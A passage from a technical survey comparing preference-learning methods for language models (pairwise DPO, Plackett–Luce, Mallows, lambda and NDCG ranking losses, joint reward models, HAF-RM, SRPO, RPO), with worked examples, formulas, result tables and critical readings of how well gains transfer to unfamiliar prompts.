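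A theorem by Zhao and colleagues generalises this problem. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of m strategies, and further training as choosing which strategy to use for which questions. They assume there are far more kinds of question than strategies or internal representations. For any such model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons, the best available model outperforms the trained one on some measure of quality by a factor of at least order √m. Neither collecting more comparisons nor collecting them online helps. This is a worst-case result, so losses on real tasks may be smaller.

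Disagreement among judges can supply some of the missing information. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the share of judges who choose the winner indicates the size of the quality gap. Earlier proofs that RLHF can find the best policy rely on this. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real disagreement follows the formula closely enough. They also prove that if the chance of winning is proportional to the quality score rather than to its exponential, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to m.

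A small number of direct scores would remove most of the problem. If people rate some answers on a scale, a number of ratings proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, however many strategies the model has. Annotators could also flag especially bad answers. In the example, this would reveal that the quick method fails on question 3.

This theorem also assumes the same mix of questions in training and in use, so it does not cover a change of distribution. The example suggests how such a change could make matters worse. If questions like the third are rare in the source domain, a model that always uses the quick method does well there. In a target domain where such questions are common, it could fail on most of them, and the source-domain comparisons would not have shown how badly it would do.

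## Do full rankings transfer better than pairwise preferences?

A ranking contains more information than a single pair, and models trained on lists of outputs usually score higher than models trained with DPO on one pair per prompt. Most of this improvement comes from training on more outputs, or from changes to the loss that also help with pairs. There is little evidence that rankings help more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

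### Three ways to train on a ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks the three summaries of the post about the flatmate as A, then C, then B, and a reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, in that order. The simplest approach is to split the ranking into three pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each. A over C and C over B each have a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and A over B has a probability of σ(2) = 0.881. The product of the three probabilities is about 0.471.

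The Plackett–Luce model instead treats the ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the three summaries, then the better of the remaining two. Rafailov and colleagues give the general formula, written here for K outputs numbered from best to worst:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

In the example, A wins the first choice with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665, and C wins the second with probability 0.731, so the whole ranking has probability of about 0.486. The formula has a DPO version because Z(x) cancels here too.

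The two results differ because separate pairwise judgements can contradict one another, which happens 13% of the time with these scores. Plackett–Luce assigns probability only to the six possible orderings, so it rules out such contradictions.

The choice of loss also changes the gradient. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three scores up or down at this point in training.

| Loss | A | C | B |
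|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| All three pairs | +0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

When training uses all three pairs, C's win over B and its loss to A cancel out. Plackett–Luce instead raises C slightly and lowers B more than it raises A. This imbalance grows with list length. For eight outputs with equal scores, Plackett–Luce lowers the last one about twice as much as it raises the first.

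Search engines have the opposite priority, since their users look mainly at the top results. A standard measure of search quality is discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+p_i)}$$

Here ψ_i is a quality label between 0 and 1, and p_i is output i's position when the outputs are ranked by the model's current scores. If A, C and B have labels of 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17, the correct order has a DCG of 1.10. Swapping A and C lowers it by 0.13, while swapping C and B lowers it by only 0.04. The *lambda loss* weights each pair's loss by how much swapping the pair would change the DCG, so errors near the top count more.

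### What a single pair leaves out

Many developers score several outputs per prompt and train on only the best and the worst. With eight outputs, this discards the order of the other six, which has 720 possibilities.

The discarded comparisons could help a model generalise. A is much longer than B, so a model trained on that pair alone might learn that longer summaries are better. C is about as long as B, so length can't explain why C ranks higher, but something else, such as C's mention of the rent, could. If models learn whatever separates winners from losers, a ranking should rule out some of the shortcuts that a single pair allows.

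A ranking still doesn't show how much better one output is than another. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) give the example of three outputs labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both sets produce the same ranking, although the outputs in the second are almost equally good.

### Different losses on the same eight outputs

Liu and colleagues' study is an early comparison of ranking losses for language models, and its main strength is that every loss used the same outputs. A model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, with prompts drawn from Reddit summarisation and HH-RLHF dialogue. A reward model trained on human preferences compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average probability of winning.

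The first two columns of results show win rates against the example outputs used for SFT, as judged by PaLM 2. For the last two, people chose the best of three models' outputs.

| Loss | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, PaLM 2 | Reddit, people | Dialogue, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% | – | – |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
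| Lambda | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

Plackett–Luce did no better than splitting the list into pairs. The lambda loss did better, but it also used the label values, which the other two losses ignore. The softmax loss uses label values too and did much worse, so using them is not enough on its own. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the lambda loss led DPO by only 1.4 points on Reddit and 1.0 on dialogue, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

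Another experiment used human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset. The lambda loss won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The test had 155 prompts, so the gap between the highest and lowest win rates was only five or six prompts.

All these tests used held-out prompts from the training datasets, so they show which losses work well on prompts like those in training but do not test transfer.

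### Ranked choices, October 2025

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) tested list-based training on familiar and less familiar prompts. They started from three post-trained models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the responses instead of human annotators. It led *RewardBench 2* but came last in Luo and colleagues' test of disputed pairs.

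The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst of the five responses. The list-based methods trained on all five, comparing either the best response with the other four or the top two, in order, with the other three. Both kinds of method needed the same five responses and scores.

Tang and Feng compared two models of choice. One is Plackett–Luce, stopped after the first one or two choices. The other, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the outputs. Each step down the order multiplies an output's chance of being chosen by a number φ between 0 and 1. With three outputs and φ at 0.5, the chances are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. For a single pair, a smoothed version gives the loss

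$$\ell = -\log\phi(x)\;\sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. The factor −log φ(x), estimated from the model's uncertainty about the next token, gives more weight to prompts on which preferences are thought to be more consistent.

The Mallows loss differs from DPO's even when both use the same pairs. If the loser's implicit reward is 5 points above the winner's, DPO's gradient is close to its maximum, while the Mallows gradient is close to zero. A mislabelled pair may therefore do less damage under the Mallows loss.

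The table shows win rates for Llama, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. UltraFeedback is the in-distribution test, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are out-of-distribution.

| Training | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| DPO, best against worst | 62.4 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-two ranking | 52.0 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
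| Plackett–Luce, top two | 64.0 | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 66.3 | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best of five | 67.6 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top two | 68.9 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Mallows training on the top two beat DPO by 6.5 points on UltraFeedback, 12.8 on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng highlight larger gains, such as 19.5 points on AlpacaEval, but these are over IPO, a weaker method. They leave DPO and SimPO out of that comparison because both are special cases of their own framework.

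Most of the lead over DPO came from changing the loss. With the same best and worst responses as DPO, the Mallows loss gained 3.9 points on UltraFeedback, 8.5 on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Including the other responses and the top-two order added another 2.6, 4.3 and 0.7 points.

The ranked data did not clearly improve transfer either. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows loss retained 0.54 of its UltraFeedback gain with one pair and 0.52 with the top two. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the figures were 0.61 and 0.65. DPO retained 0.45 on Arena-Hard, the lowest of the three, and 0.83 on length-corrected AlpacaEval, the highest.

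Length explains much of the largest gain, a 12.8-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval that shrinks to 0.7 points after the length correction. SimPO scored higher than both methods on the corrected measure, at 44.2%. Tang and Feng report no length correction for UltraFeedback or Arena-Hard.

The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, top-two Mallows training no longer had an advantage, scoring 25.8% compared with 25.9% for DPO and 27.4% for Mallows training on one pair.

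The other two starting models gave mixed results with GPT-4.1-mini. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, top-two training trailed DPO by 2.4 points with Gemma and led it by 6.3 with Mistral. On Arena-Hard, it scored within 1 point of DPO with both models but trailed SimPO by 2.4 points with Mistral. Tang and Feng's claim that their methods consistently outperform competitive baselines overstates these results.

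### Complete rankings and extra pairs

Identifying the best of five responses, or the top two, gives only a partial ranking. Tang and Feng also trained Llama on longer orderings. Ordering the top four of five responses gives a full ranking, because the remaining response must be last.

| Mallows training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
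| Full order of three | 49.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| Top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| Top three of five | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Full order of five | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Training on a full ranking of five responses beat training on a single pair by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval (0.6 after correction for length) and by 0.9 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, it did worse than training on the top two responses alone. The standard error of each uncorrected AlpacaEval score is about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard intervals overlap. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks add noise, because it is harder to order mediocre responses than to pick out the best ones.

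Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs. DPO trained on all seven scored 10 points lower on UltraFeedback than DPO trained on one pair, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. One possible reason for the lower score is overtraining, since the seven pairs reuse the same five responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO benefited from lists longer than two.

### Eight outputs and a search metric

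*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) trains directly on normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by its maximum for the list. In the example with three summaries, the correct order has an NDCG of 1, swapping the bottom two gives 0.97, and swapping the top two gives 0.88. NDCG changes only when two outputs trade places, so it has no useful gradient. The method therefore replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation, in which each output partly occupies several positions.

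Their dataset has eight responses per prompt, some from UltraFeedback and some written by a Llama 3 8B model. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels. The table gives win rates for Mistral-7B against its own SFT model, so 50% means no improvement. A different reward model judged responses to the held-out prompts from the training dataset, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the other two tests.

| Training | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
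|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 71.9 | 74.8 | 52.2 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 84.4 | 86.7 | 63.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | 85.3 | 82.8 | 61.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | 83.8 | 83.5 | 66.6 |
| Lambda | 85.1 | 86.1 | 69.1 |
| NDCG | 85.0 | 87.5 | 67.8 |

The second row separates the effect of using more responses from the effect of ranking them. DPO that pairs the best response with each of the other seven uses all eight responses but ignores the order of those seven. On AlpacaEval, this version gained 11.9 points over DPO on a single pair, and the NDCG loss added only 0.9 more. Zhao, Wang and Yin attribute DPO's improvement to the larger pool of rejected responses, because the model learns little from one very bad response.

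The larger pool raised scores on familiar prompts and on AlpacaEval by about the same amount, so it did not specifically improve transfer. DPO on one pair gained 1.13 times as much over the SFT model on AlpacaEval as on familiar prompts, and the NDCG loss gained 1.07 times as much. The two tests use different judges, so these ratios are useful only for comparing methods.

The MT-Bench results give some support for ranking losses. Plackett–Luce, lambda and NDCG all scored 3 to 8 points higher than the two DPO versions that used all eight responses. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the pattern did not hold for the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. On that model, DPO pairing the best response with each of the others scored 55.0%, compared with 53.1% for Plackett–Luce and 53.4% for NDCG.

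The version published in 2025, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, also claims that NDCG-based training improves ranking accuracy more than Bradley–Terry training does. But the earlier experiments with conservative DPO showed that more accurate ranking does not guarantee better writing.

### Richer labels and a larger change of task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, tested a larger change of task. They trained four models on UltraFeedback and then measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Their method, λ-DPO, uses separate ratings of each response's helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and fluency. It forms a probability distribution over the responses for each quality, mixes the four, and trains the model to match the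 result:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x)\,\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j}}\right]$$

Here r_i is the implicit reward of response i, and p^λ is the mixed distribution. If one response should get a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.2 each, the model learns that the last two are equally good, which a ranking without ties cannot express.

λ-DPO had a higher average accuracy than DPO on all four models, by between 1.0 point (Qwen2 7B) and 4.8 points (Llama 3 8B). But it had more responses, four kinds of label and graded ratings, while DPO had only pairs. On Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers also trained λ-DPO on one quality at a time. These versions beat DPO by 1.8 to 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the full mixture, so most of the gain did not require four qualities. They still combined more responses with graded ratings, and the experiment does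 not separate those two advantages.

Nearly all the improvement in the single-quality versions came from ARC, a science test, and MathQA. These versions scored slightly below DPO on WSC273, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The study gives no scores for the starting models and none on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, so we can't calculate how much of any gain carried over.

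### How unfamiliar are the test prompts?

UltraFeedback covers open-ended dialogue, writing, coding, translation, summarisation and factual questions. AlpacaEval's 805 questions come from several other datasets, but they are still general instructions for a chat model, so the shift from UltraFeedback is mild. Arena-Hard's 500 technical problems are a larger shift in difficulty and subject, though UltraFeedback includes technical prompts too.

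The six benchmarks Sun and colleagues use to test λ-DPO are less like chat, but not all of them are new. One is TruthfulQA, which Tang and Feng list among the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts. Unless the researchers removed the shared questions, a gain on TruthfulQA may be partly due to the model having seen them in training.

None of these four studies keeps the task fixed while changing the domain, as Karouzos and colleagues did for pairwise preferences by moving from Reddit posts to news. A controlled comparison would train one model with a pairwise loss and another with a ranking loss on the same outputs, then test both on the same new domain.

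### Errors in the order

A longer ranking also gives annotators more chances to make mistakes. Annotators often disagree about even a single pair, and a ranking of eight outputs contains 28 pairs, many of them between outputs of similar quality. Plackett–Luce treats the reported order as a single observation, so one misplaced output affects several terms in the likelihood.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, modify the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for such errors, training the model to do well even if the true ranking differs somewhat from the observed one. Their method avoids checking every possible order, of which there are 40,320 for eight outputs, and needs only about as much computation as sorting the list. They report that it largely preserves performance when the labels are clean and improves robustness when they are noisy.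 It addresses errors in the order of a given set of outputs, so it protects against unreliable labels rather than a change in the prompts.

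## Does combining two objectives beat the better of the two alone?

Researchers often train a model on two objectives, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. In most experiments with reward models, models trained on both objectives had a higher average score than models trained on either one alone, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But the models trained on both often had extra labels too, and few experiments separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the second objective.

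### Four models, two domains

A fair test needs four models that start from the same checkpoint. One gets no feedback training, one trains on the first objective, one on the second, and one on both. The three trained models use the same data and the same amount of computation, and researchers score all four on the source and target domains.

| Training | Source | Target | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
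| Neither objective | 60 | 50 | – |
| Objective A | 64 | 52 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Objective B | 66 | 53 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Both | 67 | 57 | 7/7 = 1.00 |

The combined model beats objective B, the better of the two alone, by 4 points on the target domain. It also scores above 55, the score that adding the separate gains of A and B would give.

The lead on the source domain is only 1 point, which could easily be chance, because a win rate near 50% from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 4-point lead on the target domain is also uncertain, because the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Each model would need about 1,200 comparisons for a 4-point difference to reach the usual 95% threshold.

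The way researchers choose the mixing weight can also make the comparison unfair. A combined loss often has the form (1 − α) × A + α × B, so α = 0 and α = 1 are the two single objectives. If researchers try several values of α, including 0 and 1, and report the best score on the target domain, that score can't be lower than the better single objective's. They need to choose α using held-out data from the source domain, before looking at the target scores.

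### Comparisons plus ratings

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on both comparisons and ratings. A comparison shows that summary A of a post is better than summary B. Ratings can also show what is wrong with B. For example, both summaries might get 4 points for correctness, while A gets 4 for coverage and B gets 1.

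The reward model has two output layers on top of the same language model. One produces a preference score, and the other predicts the ratings. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\|\,w_M^{\top}f(x,y)-s\,\big\|^2$$

where f(x, y) is the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and response. The weights w_S turn these numbers into a preference score, and w_M turns them into predicted ratings. D_S contains the comparisons, D_M the rated responses, and s the actual ratings. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the squared error of the predicted ratings, so predicting 3.5 and 2 for summary B costs 0.25 + 1, or 1.25.

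Zhang and colleagues argue that each objective helps the other. A reward model trained only on comparisons can rely on anything that separates winners from losers, such as length. Predicting separate ratings requires the shared representation to include several aspects of quality, which the preference score can then use. Comparisons are cheaper to collect than careful ratings. They also train the representation to separate good responses from bad ones, which helps the rating layer when rated examples are scarce.

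### What the two theorems prove

The paper supports this argument with two theorems. The first concerns a response's preference score r_S and its average predicted rating r_M:

$$r_M(x,y)\;\ge\; c\,r_S(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the responses people prefer also tend to have higher ratings, which makes the constant c positive. The constant ε allows for differences in the ratings that the preference score doesn't capture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on the preference score alone will also do reasonably well on the rated qualities.

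But a higher minimum rating doesn't guarantee a higher rating. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, responses with preference scores of 4 and 3 must have average ratings of at least 1 and 0.5. Their predicted ratings could still be 1.2 and 2.8, which would reverse their order. The proof also treats the representation f as fixed. The inequality would also hold for a rating layer added to a finished preference model, so it doesn't show that joint training improves the representation.

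The second theorem uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely labels determine a model's weights. Information from comparisons and ratings adds up, and the variance of the estimated weights is roughly the inverse of the total. If 40,000 comparisons supply 4 units of information about a shared weight and 40,000 ratings supply 1, using both reduces the variance from about 1/4 with comparisons alone to about 1/5. The paper also proves that the limit on errors in predicted preferences tightens as errors in the scores shrink.

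This argument shows that more labels help, but not that mixing the two kinds does. With 40,000 labels in total, an even split would supply 2.5 units of information, while comparisons alone would supply 4. The theorem also assumes that the only avoidable errors come from having too few labels. A reward model that has learned to favour long summaries makes a systematic error in a domain where readers want short ones, and more labels from the source domain may not correct it.

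### Separating the objective from the extra data

The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs. For the joint model, it gives the accuracy of each output layer.

| Base model | Comparisons and rated responses | Comparisons alone | Ratings alone | Joint, preference score | Joint, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 and 20,000 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
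| Gemma 2B | 400,000 and 240,000 | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 and 20,000 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 and 240,000 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback for both | 52.9 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 56.3 |

The joint model's preference score was 3.5 to 9.3 points higher than that of the better single-objective model in every row. In the first four rows, however, the joint model learned from two datasets and each single-objective model from only one.

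The 20,000 rated responses come from HelpSteer2, a dataset that people labelled under strict quality control. Adding them to 40,000 comparisons raised Mistral's accuracy by 9.3 points, while adding another 360,000 comparisons raised it by only 7.8. This could be because ratings are a better form of feedback or because HelpSteer2 is a better dataset. Researchers could test this by turning the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs and adding them to the comparisons-only model's training data. The comparisons-only scores in these four rows also come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the training settings may differ.

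The last row comes closest to equal data. The researchers made the comparisons from UltraFeedback's own ratings, so the comparisons add no new information. The joint model still led by 3.5 points, but nearly all of this came from the reasoning pairs, where accuracy rose from 36.7%, which is worse than guessing, to 49.6%, which is about as good as guessing. The joint model's preference score was also below 50% on safety and difficult chat.

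A joint model with 7 billion parameters scored 89.0%, and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 88.8%. The abstract highlights the smaller model's lead, but the difference could easily arise by chance.

### Ratings and unfamiliar data

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B reward models on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. They also trained the joint model on HelpSteer2. They then tested the models out of distribution on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on pairs from MT-Bench.

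| Reward model | Familiar, 40,000 | HHH, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | Familiar, 400,000 | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Joint, with ratings | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

The number in each heading is the number of comparisons. With 400,000 comparisons, the joint model beat the model trained on comparisons alone by 3.9 points on familiar data and by 9.8 on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test. On MT-Bench it led by only 2.2 points, and an ensemble of reward models trained on comparisons did slightly better than the joint model. The ensemble's result does not fit the paper's statement that the joint model consistently outperformed competing methods.

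GRM also combines two objectives, adding a text-generation loss to the comparison loss. Without using ratings, it gained about half to two thirds as much as the joint model on HHH-Alignment and as much or nearly as much on MT-Bench. A second objective can therefore help without a second kind of label. The transfer test has no ratings-only model, and HelpSteer2 may also have helped the joint model by making its training data more varied.

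Another experiment controlled the data better. The comparisons came from Skywork80K, and the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 samples that also appeared there, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They then used the reward models for best-of-N and PPO on prompts from Unified-Feedback, an unfamiliar source, and measured true quality with a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

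With Gemma 2B, the joint model gave the best results in both uses. GRM's best-of-N results worsened as the number of samples rose towards 405. Averaging the scores of two separate reward models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, gave worse best-of-N results than the comparisons-only model. The joint model's benefit therefore seems to come from training a shared representation, not just from having two scores. The paper plots these results without giving numbers, and no person judged the outputs.

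### The choice of base model

The choice of base model can matter about as much as the choice of loss. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 base models in two ways: with the Bradley–Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference (a dataset of comparisons), and with regression on HelpSteer2's ratings. Replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best model of similar size raised RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. Comparing a joint model with single-objective versions is therefore of little use unless they all share the same base model.

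Ahrabian and colleagues did not train a joint model. Even their regression models used some preference feedback, because the researchers chose the rating weights that best predicted held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference. A ratings-only model in a strict four-way test would need fixed weights, or weights chosen without comparisons.

### A reward loss plus a DPO loss

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, avoided the problem of extra data by applying two losses to the same comparisons. A HAF-RM reward model keeps the language model's next-token layer alongside the layer that gives the score, and training minimises

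$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HAF}}=\mathcal{L}_R+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

where 𝓛_R is the Bradley–Terry reward loss. Both losses change the language model underneath the two layers. The reward loss trains one score for the whole response, while the DPO loss trains the probability of every token in it. The researchers suggest that the DPO term acts as a regulariser, preventing the internal representation from deteriorating. When judging responses, they use only the score.

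They trained reward models separately on five datasets, three about chat and two about safety. They tested each one on held-out pairs from its own dataset, on the other datasets about the same subject, and on related parts of RewardBench. The table shows average accuracies, some of which are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Base model | Test data | Reward loss alone | DPO loss alone | Both |
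|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Same dataset | 69.5 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Phi-2 | Other datasets | 67.1 | 55.1 | 68.7 |
| Phi-2 | RewardBench | 78.9 | 47.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B base | Same dataset | 67.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B base | Other datasets | 63.8 | 56.2 | 64.7 |
| Mistral-7B base | RewardBench | 70.9 | 42.0 | 77.7 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Same dataset | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Other datasets | 68.0 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
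| Mistral-7B Instruct | RewardBench | 74.2 | 53.5 | 82.0 |

Combining both losses gave the highest average in every row. Its lead over the better single loss was 0.6 to 4.6 points on same-dataset tests and 0.9 to 2.3 points on other datasets. However, of the 15 individual same-dataset results, the combination beat both single losses in nine, tied in one and did worse than the better one in five.

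The large gains on RewardBench depend on a few results. With Mistral-7B Instruct, the combination beat the reward loss by 32.8 points when trained on AlpacaFarm data, but by an average of 1.6 points when trained on the other four datasets. The paper also gives the combination's average lead with Phi-2 on RewardBench as 8.35 points, but this is the sum of the five leads, and their mean is 1.67.

The DPO-only models were unusually poor on unfamiliar data. Several of their results were far below 50%, although Liu and colleagues write that nearly all were around 50% and interpret this as a complete loss of ability. After training on the Helpful dataset, Phi-2's implicit reward was right on only 15% of the RewardBench chat pairs. This is worse than guessing, so the implicit reward must have favoured some feature that the rejected responses shared, such as a particular length. By contrast, Lin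 and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward was only about 3 points less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data. It is surprising that adding such a misleading objective improved the reward score, and a second team would need to repeat the experiment before developers could rely on the result.

A best-of-N test comes close to the full four-way design, because random selection stands in for the model with neither objective. Phi-2 generated four responses to each prompt and Mistral generated eight. The table shows how often each method picked the response that GPT-4 Turbo ranked first.

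| Selection method | Phi-2, four responses | Mistral, eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Reward loss alone | 27.4% | 16.0% |
| DPO loss alone | 22.9% | 12.8% |
| Both | 33.8% | 18.2% |

The prompts came from the five training datasets, but Phi-2 or Mistral wrote the responses, so this tests response shift. The combination led by 6.3 and 2.2 points. In a separate RLHF experiment on chat prompts, the policy trained with the HAF-RM reward model also beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its lead grew during training. On safety prompts, the HAF-RM policy had a clear lead only in the middle of training.

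Training with the two losses one after the other may have a different effect. Ahrabian and colleagues found that reward models built on versions of Tülu 3 that had been through DPO after SFT scored 3% to 5% lower than those built on the SFT version.

### Writing a draft and revising it

*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) comb ​ines two losses to train one model both to write a summary and to improve a summary given in its prompt. The method, SRPO, trains offline on preference pairs, as DPO does.

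Let ℓ(y | ·) be the log of how much more likely the model makes y than the reference model does, given whatever follows the bar. The revision loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{rev}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12-\beta\big(\ell(y_w\mid x,y_l)-\ell(y_l\mid x,y_l)\big)\Big]^2+\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12-\beta\big(\ell(y_w\mid x,y_w)-\ell(y_l\mid x,y_w)\big)\Big]^2$$

In the first term, the model sees the prompt and the losing summary as a draft, and training makes the winner a more likely revision than the loser. In the second term, the draft is already the winner, and training teaches the model to keep it. Another loss covers drafting and revising together:

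$$L_{\mathrm{draft+rev}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\big(\ell(y_w\mid x)-\ell(y_l\mid x)+\ell(y_w\mid x,y_l)-\ell(y_l\mid x,y_w)\big)-1\Big]^2$$

The full loss is (1 − α)L_draft+rev + αL_rev. The ideal solution is provably the same for every α, so any benefit from mixing the losses must come from limited data or imperfect training.

They also prove that the ideal SRPO policy doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the training pairs, whereas DPO's does. In their example, response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons, while response 3 beats response 1 in 70% and response 2 in 75%. If all three appear equally often, response 3 has the highest average win rate, at 65%, counting a comparison with itself as 50%. If response 2 makes up 70% of the data and the others 15% each, response 1's average rises to 81% and response 3's only to 71%. With this second dataset, DPO favoured response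 1, although response 3 usually beats it. SRPO favoured response 3 with both datasets.

That proof concerns the responses in the training data, but the main experiment changed the prompts. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on Reddit comparisons and tested it on news articles from the XSum dataset. GPT-4 rated SRPO's summaries, after five revisions, above the human references 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than DPO's. SRPO's lead was smaller on Reddit posts. Revision did not improve DPO's summaries. SRPO generated six summaries of each article to reach 90%, so a comparison with equal computation would also generate six with DPO and use a reward model to choose one.

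Choi and colleagues varied α, the weight between the two losses, to test whether the model needs both. Training on the revision loss alone (α = 1) nearly matched the best result, while training on the other loss alone (α = 0) fell short. Mixing them gave some improvement, mainly on XSum, but the paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The loss at α = 0 also already includes revision, so the ablation has no model trained with this kind of loss only to write drafts. The ablation therefore shows that most of the benefit came from learning to revise, and it gives weaker evidence that the mixture helps on unfamiliar prompts.

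### Preference plus likelihood

DPO can make even the preferred output less likely, and a common remedy is to add an SFT term that rewards the model for giving that output a high probability. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthetic Data Strategies for Domain-Specific Generative Retrieval*, use one such loss, regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

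where |y_w| is the length of the preferred output in tokens. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, two policies had the same DPO loss, although the preferred response a had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.09 under the second. If a is one token long and α is 1, the new term adds 0.11 to the first policy's loss and 2.41 to the second's, so training now favours the first. Unlike a KL penalty on the model's own samples, this needs no new outputs.

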